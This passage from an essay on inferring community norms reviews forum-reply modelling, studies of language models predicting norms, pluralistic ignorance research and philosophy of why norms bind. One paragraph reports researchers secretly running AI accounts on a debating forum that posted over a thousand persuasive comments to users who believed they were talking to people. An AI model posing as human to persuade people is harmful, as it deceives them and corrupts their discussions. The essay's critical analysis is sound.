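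Gerard and Volkova also acknowledge more serious risks. If a group routinely encourages something harmful, replies that encourage it will lie in a dense region, and nothing in the method corrects for this. People who coordinate their posts or votes could also shift what the model learns. They conclude that DGRO should serve as an "analytical instrument", and not as a way to prepare a model for use, unless the community consents and there is some form of governance. This seems right. Their claim to be descriptive is also strongest when DGRO is used this way, because a researcher could use the density to study what a forum's replies look like without training anything. If she trains a model that answers members, the model adds replies of the favoured kind to the forum, and a description of the forum's existing replies doesn't settle whether members have any reason to want that.

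### Asking a model what is appropriate

Language models also learn norms from ordinary training on text, without any data from a particular community. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) measured how well models do this. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. 555 Americans had already rated 50 scenarios each, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked language models to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

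GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and missed them by 0.68 points on a typical scenario. Each of the 555 participants was further from the averages. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, as participants had to, GPT-4.5 was still closer to the averages than 553 of them. Three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were each closer than at least 96% of participants.

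The comparison with individuals is less impressive than it sounds, because the models predicted an average, while each person gave her own rating. Suppose five people rate a scenario 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and all of them know that the average is 5. Their ratings still differ from it by 1.6 points on average, and a model that guesses 5.5 is closer to it than four of the five people.

Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared norm as they see it, not their own taste. If so, a rating far from the average is a mistake about the norm. But someone who rates singing on the bus 8 because she thinks people should be free to do it may know exactly how others feel about it. Krupka and Weber paid their raters to match one another because they wanted the shared judgement rather than personal opinions. Strimling and colleagues' averages probably mix the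 two. Either way, they measure what people call appropriate, which is closer to an injunctive norm than anything DGRO extracts, and they cover things that people rarely do. The 89% figure also holds however one interprets the comparison with individuals.

People gave reading in church an average rating of 6.4, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the model treated reading as something that would disturb a service. GPT-4.5 also estimated 1.3 for mumbling at the cinema, which people rated 4.0, perhaps because mumbling sounds bad in general but is the considerate way to talk during a film. The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60, so a researcher can't treat agreement between several models as independent confirmation of a norm.

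Being accurate about Americans also doesn't make a model accurate about differences between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey averages did. For a given scenario, the correlation across societies between the estimates and the survey averages was only 0.23 to 0.33.

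The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about how cultures differ over sex than over newspapers. Asking the models in the local language helped a little. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allowed a clean comparison because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models recovered the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

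When Eriksson and colleagues didn't name a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to the ones they gave about the United States. A developer who asks a model what is "appropriate" without saying where may therefore get roughly the answer the model would give about the United States.

None of the survey's samples was nationally representative, and on average 70% of each society's respondents were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates, so the high share of students probably isn't the main reason the estimates were poor.

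### What upvoted comments have in common

An online forum is a much smaller unit than a country, and researchers can use its votes directly. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) took 16,000 comments, half from 2016 and half from 2022, that had scored in roughly the top 5% of their forums. The comments came from 80 Reddit forums. The researchers gave GPT-4o each comment, along with the one it replied to, and asked for up to three keywords explaining why it was highly upvoted. After grouping similar keywords, they had 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022.

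A few values appeared in nearly every forum. Humour, for example, appeared in all 80 forums in 2016 and in all but the legal advice forum in 2022. Other values, such as resilience, appeared in only a handful. Two people checked 160 of the comments and found that 77% of the values GPT-4o had named were present in them.

Upvotes are better evidence of approval than density is, because each one requires someone to click. But the sample left out comments that moderators had removed. Some forums forbid personal anecdotes, and "personal" didn't appear among their values. Voters there may dislike anecdotes, or they may never have had the chance to upvote one. The values therefore reflect both what moderators allow and what voters reward.

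Goyal and colleagues also extracted values only from comments that had done well, so they had no unpopular comments for comparison. GPT-4o labelled about half of the 2016 comments humorous, but if half of the unpopular comments were jokes too, humour didn't help anyone win votes. Similarly, the visitor to the cafeteria has to know how many diners would return their trays without a norm. The researchers made the problem worse by telling the model in the prompt that the comment had succeeded and asking why.

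They did use low-scoring comments in a separate test of whether polite, supportive and agreeable comments get more votes. In more than three quarters of the forums with a clear result, these comments were less likely to be highly upvoted.

In a small number of cases, GPT-4o evaluated the community's taste by its own standards instead of describing it. It could answer "N/A" if it judged that a comment didn't deserve its votes, and it did so 135 times, most often citing offensive language.

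*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell popular comments from unpopular ones. The 75,000 comments came from 15 forums, half from the top 5% by score and half from the bottom 70%. The study measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random popular comment above a random unpopular one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A toxicity detector, inverted so that inoffensive comments ranked highest, scored 0.45, worse than guessing. The best prompted language model, GPT-4o, scored 0.62 when given a description of the forum and the comment being answered. A much smaller model trained on labelled comments scored 0.71 with the same information, and another kind of model, trained separately for each forum, averaged 0.74. These figures aren't comparable with DGRO's, because Gerard and Volkova compared replies to the same question and did not exclude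 a middle range of scores.

In *VASTU*, Goyal and colleagues emphasise that models given plain prompts missed more than 80% of the popular comments. They attribute this to the models' preference for effort and polish over in-jokes and swearing, and their examples support this explanation. But the prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% of its forum, so a model that took the question literally had good reason to say no most of the time, even though half the test comments were in the top 5%. The prompted models also predate 2026, and newer ones may do better.

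The gap between 0.62 and 0.71 is stronger evidence, because both models could answer only "high" or "low". It suggests that labelled examples teach a model something about upvotes that a description of the forum doesn't. It is less clear how much of this is specific to each community. One model trained on all 15 forums scored 0.73, almost the same as the 0.74 for models trained on one forum each. Much of what they learned may be true of Reddit in general, although the pooled model could also have used a comment's subject to identify its forum.

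## How far can visible acceptance depart from what members privately think?

Members of a forum could laugh along with jokes about newcomers for years even though most dislike the jokes. They might be hiding their dislike to stay on good terms with the regulars, or each might believe that everyone else finds the jokes funny.

The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), used the term *preference falsification* for conveying a preference in public that differs from one's private preference. Econlib quotes his definition of a private preference as what someone would express "in the absence of social pressures". *Pluralistic ignorance*, a term the psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport introduced in 1931, occurs when members of a group misjudge one another's attitudes or private behaviour and mostly err in the same direction.

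Hiding one's own views and misjudging other people's can each occur without the other. Citizens of a police state may all know that their neighbours hate the government, yet still praise it because critics go to prison. Students who wrongly think their classmates drink heavily may drink more to keep up, without ever claiming to approve of heavy drinking.

But people who hide their own views often misjudge other people's, because they tend to take others' behaviour at face value. In a review of the research, *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, Miller (2023) describes an experiment he and Cathy McFarland published in 1987. Participants who found an assignment confusing didn't ask the experimenter for help. They said they had been afraid of embarrassment, but assumed the others had kept quiet because they understood.

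### Why a disliked practice can last

In Kuran's model, someone who speaks up gains *expressive utility*, the satisfaction of saying what she really thinks, but may lose *reputational utility* if others think less of her. Suppose ten colleagues all dislike the long drinking lunch that their office holds on Fridays. Write *e* for what a colleague would gain by openly refusing to go. Refusing costs her 10 in reputation if nobody else refuses, and 1 less for each colleague who already does. With *k* colleagues refusing, she refuses too if

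$$e \ge 10 - k$$

If the ten values of *e* are 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, the boldest colleague refuses at once, which leads the next one to refuse, and soon nobody goes to lunch. But if the boldest colleague's value is 9 instead of 10, nobody refuses and all ten attend every Friday. The lunch is empty in one office and full in the other, although everyone in both dislikes it. Mark Granovetter analysed chains like this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978).

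The lunch can continue even if the colleagues know how unpopular it is, as long as anyone who refuses alone would still face a penalty, such as the manager's displeasure. If they wrongly think most of the others enjoy it, they will also overestimate how many people a refusal would offend.

Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, argue that the two mechanisms break down at different speeds. When people have been hiding their views, a few who speak up can set off a sudden collapse, which is how Kuran explained the fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe. When people have been misinformed about what is normal, behaviour tends to change slowly, as better information reaches them. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a sudden change doesn't prove that people had been hiding their views, since they may have changed their minds.

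### What students thought of campus drinking

The best-known evidence of pluralistic ignorance comes from American colleges. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes a 1986 study in which Perkins and Berkowitz asked students which of five statements best matched their own attitude to drinking. Almost two thirds chose a moderate one, that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements, but over 60% thought one of those two described the general attitude on campus.

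Students also misjudge how much others drink. A later survey of more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges, which Perkins worked on, found that real consumption was mostly far lower than students thought, according to The Daily Princetonian (2005). This mistake concerns a descriptive norm, whereas the one in the 1986 study concerned an injunctive norm.

In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than their friends and the average student. Over a semester, men's attitudes moved toward the position they mistakenly attributed to the average student, while women's did not. A false belief about a norm can therefore become true if enough people adjust their views to fit it.

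Schroeder and Prentice then tested what happens when students learn about the mistake. They assigned 452 new Princeton students, in groups, to one of two discussions. In one, students heard that their peers were less comfortable with drinking than most people assumed, and talked about why. In the other, they discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, 143 students answered questions about their drinking. Those who had discussed the misperception reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the others.

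The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = .05), and it relies on students' own reports. The experiment had no group without a discussion, because university officials didn't want to leave some students without help. A 1992 survey on the same campus found averages of 5.4 drinks for men and 3.0 for women. In the experiment, men averaged 3.81 after discussing the misperception and 5.81 after the other discussion, and women averaged 2.29 and 4.02. Both sexes were below the survey average after the misperception discussion and above it after the other one, so part of the gap may come from unusually heavy drinking in the comparison group.

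It is also unclear why the discussion worked. Beforehand, students rated their own comfort with drinking at 6.98 on a scale from 1 to 11 and the average student's at 7.76. By the follow-up these ratings were 7.06 and 7.31, but the gap had narrowed by about as much among students who had never heard of the misperception. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that the discussion weakened the pressure to drink by showing students that approval wasn't unanimous, even though it didn't lower their estimate of the average.

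Even the original gap was small. Both 6.98 and 7.76 are above the middle of the scale, so the new students were on average fairly comfortable with campus drinking. They overestimated support for the norm, but more than a few of them did support it.

Ross and Wang have a more basic doubt about studies like these. They think a typical student who drinks heavily may have no settled view about whether she or anyone else should. If a researcher asks how comfortable she is, she will circle a number, but that doesn't show she had an opinion beforehand. They also treat "private" preferences as an idealisation, because people usually express their hidden views to someone, such as close friends or an online group that shares them. If so, an anonymous questionnaire records what a person says in one more setting, though one with less pressure than most.

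### Saudi men and women's work

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men attended sessions of 30 people from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their session had agreed, and were paid for accuracy. About three quarters guessed too low.

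Half of the men learned the true level of support. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a mobile service that matches women with jobs. Among men who weren't told, 23% chose the service, and the information raised this by 9 percentage points. The whole effect came from men who had underestimated support. Their sign-up rate rose from 21% to about 33%, while the rate among the others, which was 31% without the information, didn't change.

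Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again and asked about their wives:

| Since the experiment, the wife had | Husband not given the true number | Change when he was |
|---|---|---|
| applied for a job outside the home | 6% | up 10 points |
| interviewed for one | 1% | up 5 points |
| started working outside the home | not reported here | no detectable change |

The experiment was too small to rule out an effect on employment, and the answers came from husbands rather than employers. But in a separate experiment with a Saudi survey company, the researchers measured what people did. The company offered about 300 women a day of interviewing work, either from home or, for 20% more pay, in shopping malls. When the company told them before they chose that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women's work, the share choosing the malls rose from 18%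 to 33%, and the share who turned up there from 15% to 26%.

The men could have told the researchers what they thought a university wanted to hear. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some men in the national survey a list of policies and asked only how many they supported. Other men got the same list plus an item on women working, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gave the share who supported that item. This method put support at 80%, almost the same as when the researchers asked directly, even though no man had to reveal his own view.

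Only 4% of the men in the national survey had a wife working outside the home, so an observer who relied on behaviour would have drawn a very different conclusion. But a man can think that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to, and she may not want a job or may be unable to find one. So the 4% doesn't measure disapproval, and we can't infer from the 82% how many women would work if everyone knew what others privately thought.

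The men in Riyadh were only moderately wrong about one another's views. On average, supporters of women's work underestimated the others' support by 6.7 percentage points, and opponents underestimated it by 11. The typical participant therefore seems to have known that he was in the majority and underestimated only its size. Errors were larger in the national survey, where 92% of men guessed too low, perhaps because they were no longer guessing about their neighbours. Men who rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives also made much larger errors than men who often did, so silence may have sustained the misperception more than lying did.

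### Support for climate action

A similar gap appears in nearly every country when researchers ask about climate change. Andre, Boneva and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024). According to the University of Bonn's release, *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024), most country samples had about 1,000 people, interviewed by telephone in rich countries and in person in poor ones.

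Overall, 69% of respondents said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Our World in Data reports that, on average, respondents guessed that 43% of people in their country would say the same. People underestimated support in every country.

Saying yes to an interviewer is easier than giving up 1% of one's income, and nobody in the survey had to pay. If fewer than 69% really would, a guess of 43% may have been closer to what others would do than to what they would say. People with little information also tend to guess percentages near the middle, which makes them underestimate large majorities. This could explain some of the 26-point gap, but not all of it, since 43% is below half. The Saudi study doesn't have the first problem, because the men gave up a gift card.

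### Popular because it is popular

Popularity on a website can mislead people even when nobody hides a view or misjudges anyone else's. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), often called the Music Lab experiment. They invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

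The download counts made hits bigger and harder to predict. The songs most popular with visitors who saw no counts rarely did badly when counts were shown, and the least popular rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere. "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but came first in one world and 40th in another.

Salganik and Watts later inverted a popularity ranking of songs, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they report that the false popularity became real for most songs, though the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run.

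In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Coco Krumme and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the original data and found that the counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. So the downloads were probably sincere. An observer of one world would have good evidence that people who downloaded "Lockdown" liked it, but not that they preferred it to songs they had never played.

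Votes can change later votes too. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, experimented on a news site where users rated one another's comments. Over five months, they randomly gave 4,049 comments an immediate upvote and 1,942 an immediate downvote, and left about 95,000 alone. The false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and raised its final score by 25% on average. The false downvote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it.

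If one early vote boosts a comment's score by 25%, a comment that would have scored 50 gets about 62 and overtakes one with 55. A developer who trains a model on such scores would teach it that this community prefers the boosted comment, when that comment would have lost without the early vote. Averaging over thousands of pairs helps if early votes are random, but not if they usually come from the same few people.

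### Whose acceptance is visible online?

Stefan Wojcik and Adam Hughes of the Pew Research Center found in *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of the tweets from that group. Manski's bounds show how little we can learn about silent members by counting active ones, but heavy posters also distort what others see of the members who do post. If 100 members of a forum are hostile to newcomers and each post ten times a week, while 900 are friendly and each post once, the hostile members write 1,000 of the week's 1,900 posts, or 53%, although they make up a tenth of the forum. Gerard and Volkova's density score has this weakness because it counts replies rather than people.

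The members who post most may also hold unusual views. Miller's review cites research finding that people who communicate on social media tend to have more extreme positions, and that a politically extreme minority creates most of the political content users see. Even before the internet, students at Vassar, a liberal American college, overestimated how liberal their peers were, which Korte (1972) attributed to a conspicuous minority of very liberal students and staff.

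Reddit doesn't show who cast a vote, so members have little reason to hide their opinions when they vote, and more reason when they comment under a name that the regulars recognise. If a forum is full of jokes about newcomers but members secretly downvote them, those members may be playing along in public with something they dislike. However, early votes can still influence later voters, and moderators affect what members can vote on.

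In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large Reddit forums over ten months. They trained a classifier for each forum to recognise what its moderators would remove, then compared the classifiers' predictions. They found that some norms held almost everywhere, such as those against personal attacks and racist abuse, while others belonged to a group of forums or to just one. The results describe what moderators enforce well, but they don't show whether members agree. Moderators in most of these forums also removed abuse and criticism of moderators, so a reader of the remaining comments would tend to overestimate how content members were with the moderators.

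In *What Makes Online Communities "Better"?* (2022), Galen Weld, Amy Zhang and Tim Althoff surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about 2,151 forums and found that moderators wanted their communities to be 56.7% less democratic than other members did. Someone who infers a community's values from what moderators leave in place may therefore learn mainly what the moderators value.

Some apparent members aren't people. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a debating forum, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts there for months. The accounts had posted more than a thousand comments, and users had awarded them over 100 "deltas", the forum's mark for a comment that changes someone's mind. Those users believed they were talking to other people, so the awards are evidence of what persuades the forum, but the comments are not evidence of what its members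 say. Outsiders also can't directly measure how many votes come from bots or organised groups, because they can't see who voted.

### Is an unpopular norm still the norm?

Someone who studies community regularities might reply that a rule is the norm if everybody follows it, expects others to follow it and punishes those who don't, whether or not anyone likes it. The expectations in Bicchieri's account needn't be correct either.

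This reply is right for many purposes. Katz's survey of American college students, published in 1931, found that most white fraternity members had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities but consistently voted to exclude them because they thought the others objected. A Black student who wanted to know whether a fraternity would admit him needed to know how members voted, and a survey of their private views would have misled him. Similarly, a newcomer to the office with the Friday lunch should expect trouble if she refuses to go, even though all her colleagues would like to refuse too.

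A community's norm isn't enough to show that its members privately approve of it. The fraternity's voting record was accurate, but it didn't justify telling a university that white students opposed integration. Similarly, a developer may be able to say that a model's jokes about newcomers resemble those a forum accepts, but she needs other evidence to say that members like them. Krupka and Weber's matching game can't provide that evidence, because raters can all share a mistaken belief about their community.

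The reply also fails for forecasts of what happens once people learn what others think. Suppose the second office holds a secret ballot on the Friday lunch, and the result makes refusing easier, lowering the threshold by 2, so that a colleague now refuses if *e* ≥ 8 − *k*. Three colleagues now refuse without waiting for anyone else. Their refusal leads three more to refuse, then another three, and finally the last. Attendance falls from ten to zero, which nobody could have predicted from the record of past Fridays. According to Katz and Schanck (1938), whom Miller quotes, support for Prohibition in the United States collapsed "like a punctured balloon" after polls showed how unpopular it was.

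But someone who knew only people's private opinions could easily predict too much change. In Riyadh, 87% of the men supported women's work, yet two thirds of those who learned this still took the gift card. Miller gives several reasons why correcting people's beliefs about what others think often has less effect than hoped. People may not believe figures that contradict what they see around them, and those who do revise their beliefs usually do so only partly. Even when a parent in the 1950s knew that most white neighbours wouldn't mind her child playing with Black children, she might still have feared the few who would. Learning that most people accept climate science doesn't make it pleasant to argue with someone who rejects it.

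Corrections may work better when people mainly fear being taken advantage of. Michael Wenzel (2005) told Australian taxpayers that they had underestimated others' support for honest reporting of deductions. Tax records showed that they then claimed fewer deductions than taxpayers who hadn't been told this.

A forum could survey its members anonymously, asking whether they like the jokes and what share of the others they think do. If most dislike the jokes but guess that most others enjoy them, they have misjudged each other, and publishing the results might be enough to change what people post. If members guess correctly that the jokes are unpopular but post them anyway, the results would tell them little new, and the moderators would need to find out what members think would happen to someone who stopped laughing.

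## Does a common practice give anyone a reason to follow it?

Suppose the forum's survey shows that most members do enjoy the jokes about newcomers. A new member would then know what people there do, what they approve of and what they privately like, but he could still ask why he should join in.

David Hume described this gap in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he remarked that writers on morality move from how things are to how they ought to be without explaining the step. Likewise, however many people returned their trays, the stranger in the cafeteria needed a further premise to conclude that she ought to return hers.

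In *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, a summary of her book on the subject, Valentini (2024) considers three familiar principles that might explain why people have reason to follow a common practice: we ought not to expose others to harm, disappoint their legitimate expectations or free-ride on their cooperation. Each often supports doing what a norm requires, as when a driver avoids endangering people by stopping at a red light. But the rule still applies on an empty road, where there is nobody to endanger, and a waiter who knows that a customer never tips has no expectation to disappoint. The principles therefore give people reasons to do things that norms happen to require, without showing that anyone has a reason to do something *because* a norm requires it. Valentini rejects the view that norms never give people this further kind of reason, which she calls "deflationary".

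### Two senses of "normative"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "normative". McPherson (2016), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, separates two of its senses by inventing a rule that you must touch your nose while making any chess move. The rule isn't part of chess and nobody follows it, but it is a standard that actions can meet or violate, and we can easily tell which players violate it. McPherson calls such a standard *generically* normative. A player who learns that she has been breaking the nose rule for years has no reason to change how she plays.

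The nose rule lacks *authoritative* normativity. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) note that they have elsewhere called this kind "robust" and the other kind "formal". McPherson imagines someone who concludes that morality requires her to stay and help, but that the prudent choice is to take the money and run. She then asks what she ought to do. She already knows which choice is moral and which is prudent, so she must be asking about an "ought" that settles the conflict between them. Some philosophers doubt that there is any authoritative "ought" beyond the moral one, the prudential one and so on. McPherson replies that the woman's question would then be empty, although it looks like one that a person could agonise over.

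A rule can apply to people regardless of what they want and still lack this authority. Philippa Foot's example, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), is the rule that an invitation written in the third person must be answered in the third person. The rule applies even to a man who considers it nonsense, and he is rude if he ignores it. But Foot says that considerations of etiquette have no "automatic reason-giving force", and that such a man could be right that they give him no reason to act (quoted in Hauptli, *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*, 2013).

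Foot thought morality was in the same position. Someone who doesn't care about moral ends and acts wickedly is wicked, but he isn't irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), readers often mistakenly think she reduced morality to convention. She in fact held that facts about human life determine what morality requires, and that self-interest gives everyone reasons regardless of their desires. According to Voorhoeve, she struggled throughout her career with whether it is rational to act morally, and she changed her answer more than once. Her observation about etiquette doesn't depend on the comparison with morality, and it applies directly to a cafeteria or a forum. A newcomer can break the local rules and earn the regulars' criticism without ignoring any reason he had.

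But etiquette also differs from the nose rule, because people are embarrassed to hear that they have been rude. To explain this, Woods (2018) imagines "schmetiquette" in *The Authority of Formality*, a set of rules that covers the same ground as etiquette but gives slightly different verdicts. Saying that nobody here cares about the rule is a complete defence for breaching schmetiquette, but not for being rude.

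Woods explains this by arguing that etiquette is *in force*, meaning that a group treats people who break its rules as liable to criticism and its members want to avoid that liability. He develops this idea from Hart's internal point of view. He argues that members then have a reason to respect the rules because the rules are theirs. That reason may be weak. If Woods has little reason to be polite, he has little reason of this kind to avoid playing practical jokes on his friend Fulya, even if etiquette flatly forbids it.

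The hard case for this account is Rosa Parks, who in 1955 refused to give up her seat to a white passenger on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. When a reviewer raised her example, Woods accepted that she was liable to criticism under a norm that was presumably in force. But he says a person can be liable to criticism without deserving it, just as someone who harmlessly wanders over a do-not-cross line may be liable to prosecution without deserving it. Parks had overwhelming reason to break the norm, and Woods thinks anyone who criticised her would have been doing something seriously immoral.

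Woods can say that the norm didn't give Parks even a slight reason to move, because on his account a norm gives a person a reason only if she stands in the right relation to the group's acceptance of it, for example by sharing the group's wish to avoid criticism. But he also says that his view doesn't need Samuel Scheffler's proposed restriction that immoral demands give nobody any reason. Without that restriction, his view implies that a white passenger who shared the town's attitudes had some reason to help keep the bus segregated, which is hard to believe.

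It is also unclear whose norm segregated seating was. Most of Montgomery's bus passengers were Black, and they boycotted the buses for more than a year after Parks's arrest. An observer who had recorded where people sat in the months before the arrest would have found that nearly everyone complied, and might have concluded that the whole town shared the norm.

### Calling back

Some practices give people reasons that are easier to explain. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described how local telephone calls in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off after three minutes. If both people rang back, each got a busy signal, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. The residents settled on a custom in which the original caller rang back. Once the custom existed, each person had a reason to do her part because other people did theirs.

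Suppose reconnecting is worth 1 to the caller, ringing back costs her *c* in effort, and a share *p* of people follow the custom. If she rings back, she gets through when the other person waits, which happens with probability *p*. If she waits, they reconnect only when the other person ignores the custom and rings her. She does better by ringing back if

$$p - c > 1 - p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1+c}{2}$$

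When *c* is 0.2, the caller should ring back if more than 60% of people follow the custom. To conclude that she should, she needs an observer's count of how many people follow it and the premise that she wants to finish the conversation, which few people would dispute. Lewis thought there was a presumption in favour of conforming to any convention, because people who conform serve their own preferences and other people's.

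Clearing a cafeteria tray is different, because a diner who leaves hers on the table still benefits when others clear theirs. Anderson (2000) reports in *Beyond Homo Economicus* that most theorists think coordination explains only a narrow range of norms, since most social problems give somebody an incentive to break the rule.

Coordination can also support exclusion. Suppose the men who trade grain in a town make their deals over lunch at a club that doesn't admit women. Each man wants to eat where the others eat, so the custom continues even if none of them cares about the club's rule. The custom gives each man a reason to go to the club, but it doesn't give women who trade grain a reason to stay away. Nor does it give the traders as a group a reason to keep meeting there, because a restaurant open to everyone would serve just as well. Lewis's theory can explain why a man who dislikes the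 rule keeps going, but it can't settle whether the deals he would lose by leaving matter more than the deals the women lose, since only the preferences of the people already inside keep the custom stable.

### Respect for other people's commitments

Valentini's own proposal is meant to cover norms that solve no problem of coordination. In an earlier paper, Valentini, in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, argues from two premises:

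1. We have an obligation to respect people's genuine commitments, provided those commitments are morally permissible. Other considerations can override this obligation.
2. Norms exist because people are committed to them, so breaking a norm fails to respect the commitments of those who support it.

Valentini concludes that we have an obligation, which again can be outweighed, to respect norms whose supporters' commitments are genuine and permissible. She defines a commitment as a robust intention, so someone who supports queuing only until they are at the back isn't committed to it. In the 2024 summary, she adds that respecting the commitment mustn't be too burdensome.

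In one of Valentini's cases, the Rossi family borrow their campsite neighbours' barbecue and pans while the neighbours are away for the day, then clean everything and put it back. The neighbours never notice. Valentini thinks the Rossis did something wrong, though not very wrong. The rules of property could just as acceptably have allowed harmless borrowing, so she thinks only the existing norm can explain why it was wrong. Her other everyday example is her German father-in-law, who stopped at a red light late at night in a village with nobody about. She admits this example is weaker, since most southern Italians would see nothing wrong with driving on.

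A post on the American Philosophical Association's blog (2025) questions attempts to explain manners by moral respect. A foreign guest's mistake at the table wouldn't make a sane host doubt his own worth, yet it seems important to learn the local customs. Valentini can partly answer this objection, because a guest can disregard what a host cares about without making him doubt his worth. The post's alternative is that we have reason to do what's done simply because that's what's done. This needs some limit, since in some places what's done is to refuse to seat certain people at the table.

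On Valentini's account, a commitment creates no obligation if it denies that people have equal moral status. In her example, a baker's apprentice is committed to racist views and doesn't want to sell bread rolls to customers from ethnic minorities. The baker needn't accommodate the apprentice even slightly. Similarly, a caste society's commitment to keeping lower castes apart creates no obligation for anyone. Valentini's account therefore handles exclusion better than Woods's, which might give an unjust norm a little weight.

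But Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, objects that the verdict in the baker's case comes entirely from a belief in equality, not from respect for agency. If the baker shared her apprentice's racism, Valentini's theory alone wouldn't show that she was wrong. Nieswandt then changes the case so that the apprentice cares about sustainability and won't serve customers who bring plastic bags. This commitment is probably permissible, but the baker would lose sales. Nieswandt can't predict what Valentini would say, and suspects that one could reach either answer depending on how one describes the costs.

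Nieswandt also imagines a neighbour who parades down the street every morning dressed only in a flag and wants passers-by to stand to attention. His wish is sincere and harmless, and granting it would take little effort, but she doesn't think passers-by owe him anything. If one person's commitment can't create a duty, she asks, why should a commitment that people hold as part of a social practice create one?

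The equality objection doesn't defeat Valentini's account, because any acceptable account of norms needs an independent way to rule out bad norms, and Valentini openly leaves readers to supply their own. The flag example is a bigger problem. Valentini could accept that passers-by have a very weak obligation to stand to attention, or explain what a shared practice adds, but neither is easy.

Valentini suggests testing whether a commitment is genuine by asking whether people would still support the norm on reflection, leaving aside the penalties for breaking it. A record of compliance doesn't show whether they would. She says that if people queued only because each wrongly believed that the others accepted queuing, the norm would be a kind of illusion. The office workers who all secretly dislike the Friday lunch would therefore have no obligation of this kind to attend. An observer who deliberately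 sets aside what members think, as Gerard and Volkova do, leaves out the facts that would give the norm its authority on her account.

### A presumption in favour of settled norms

Helen Nissenbaum takes a more cautious approach in her work on privacy. She argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and *Privacy in Context* (2010) that people want information to flow in ways that suit the setting, not simply to stay secret. The norms for a setting specify the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. A patient tells her doctor how much she drinks, and the doctor may tell a specialist in confidence. If the doctor told her employer, he would breach *contextual integrity*, even if the information was accurate and the employer told no one else.

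Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the settled norm, but allows people to overrule it. Someone who wants to change the flow of medical information has to show that the new practice has better effects on things like freedom, fairness and power, and better serves the purpose of the setting, which here is health. The presumption makes sense where a custom has adapted to needs that nobody has written down. Patients might stop telling doctors about their drinking if employers could find out, and an outsider might not foresee this.

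Suppose that estate agents in a town customarily tell sellers each buyer's religion, and sellers use this to turn people away. An agent who stops breaches the settled norm, so the presumption is against her at first. She can easily overcome it, because the custom denies people homes because of their faith and nobody needs it to sell a house. But she has to make the case for stopping, while the other agents don't have to justify carrying on. If nobody makes that case, the custom continues, and the people it harms most may have the least power to object. Nissenbaum recognised that her approach was conservative in this way. The values that defeat the custom also come from outside it, as they did with Valentini's baker.

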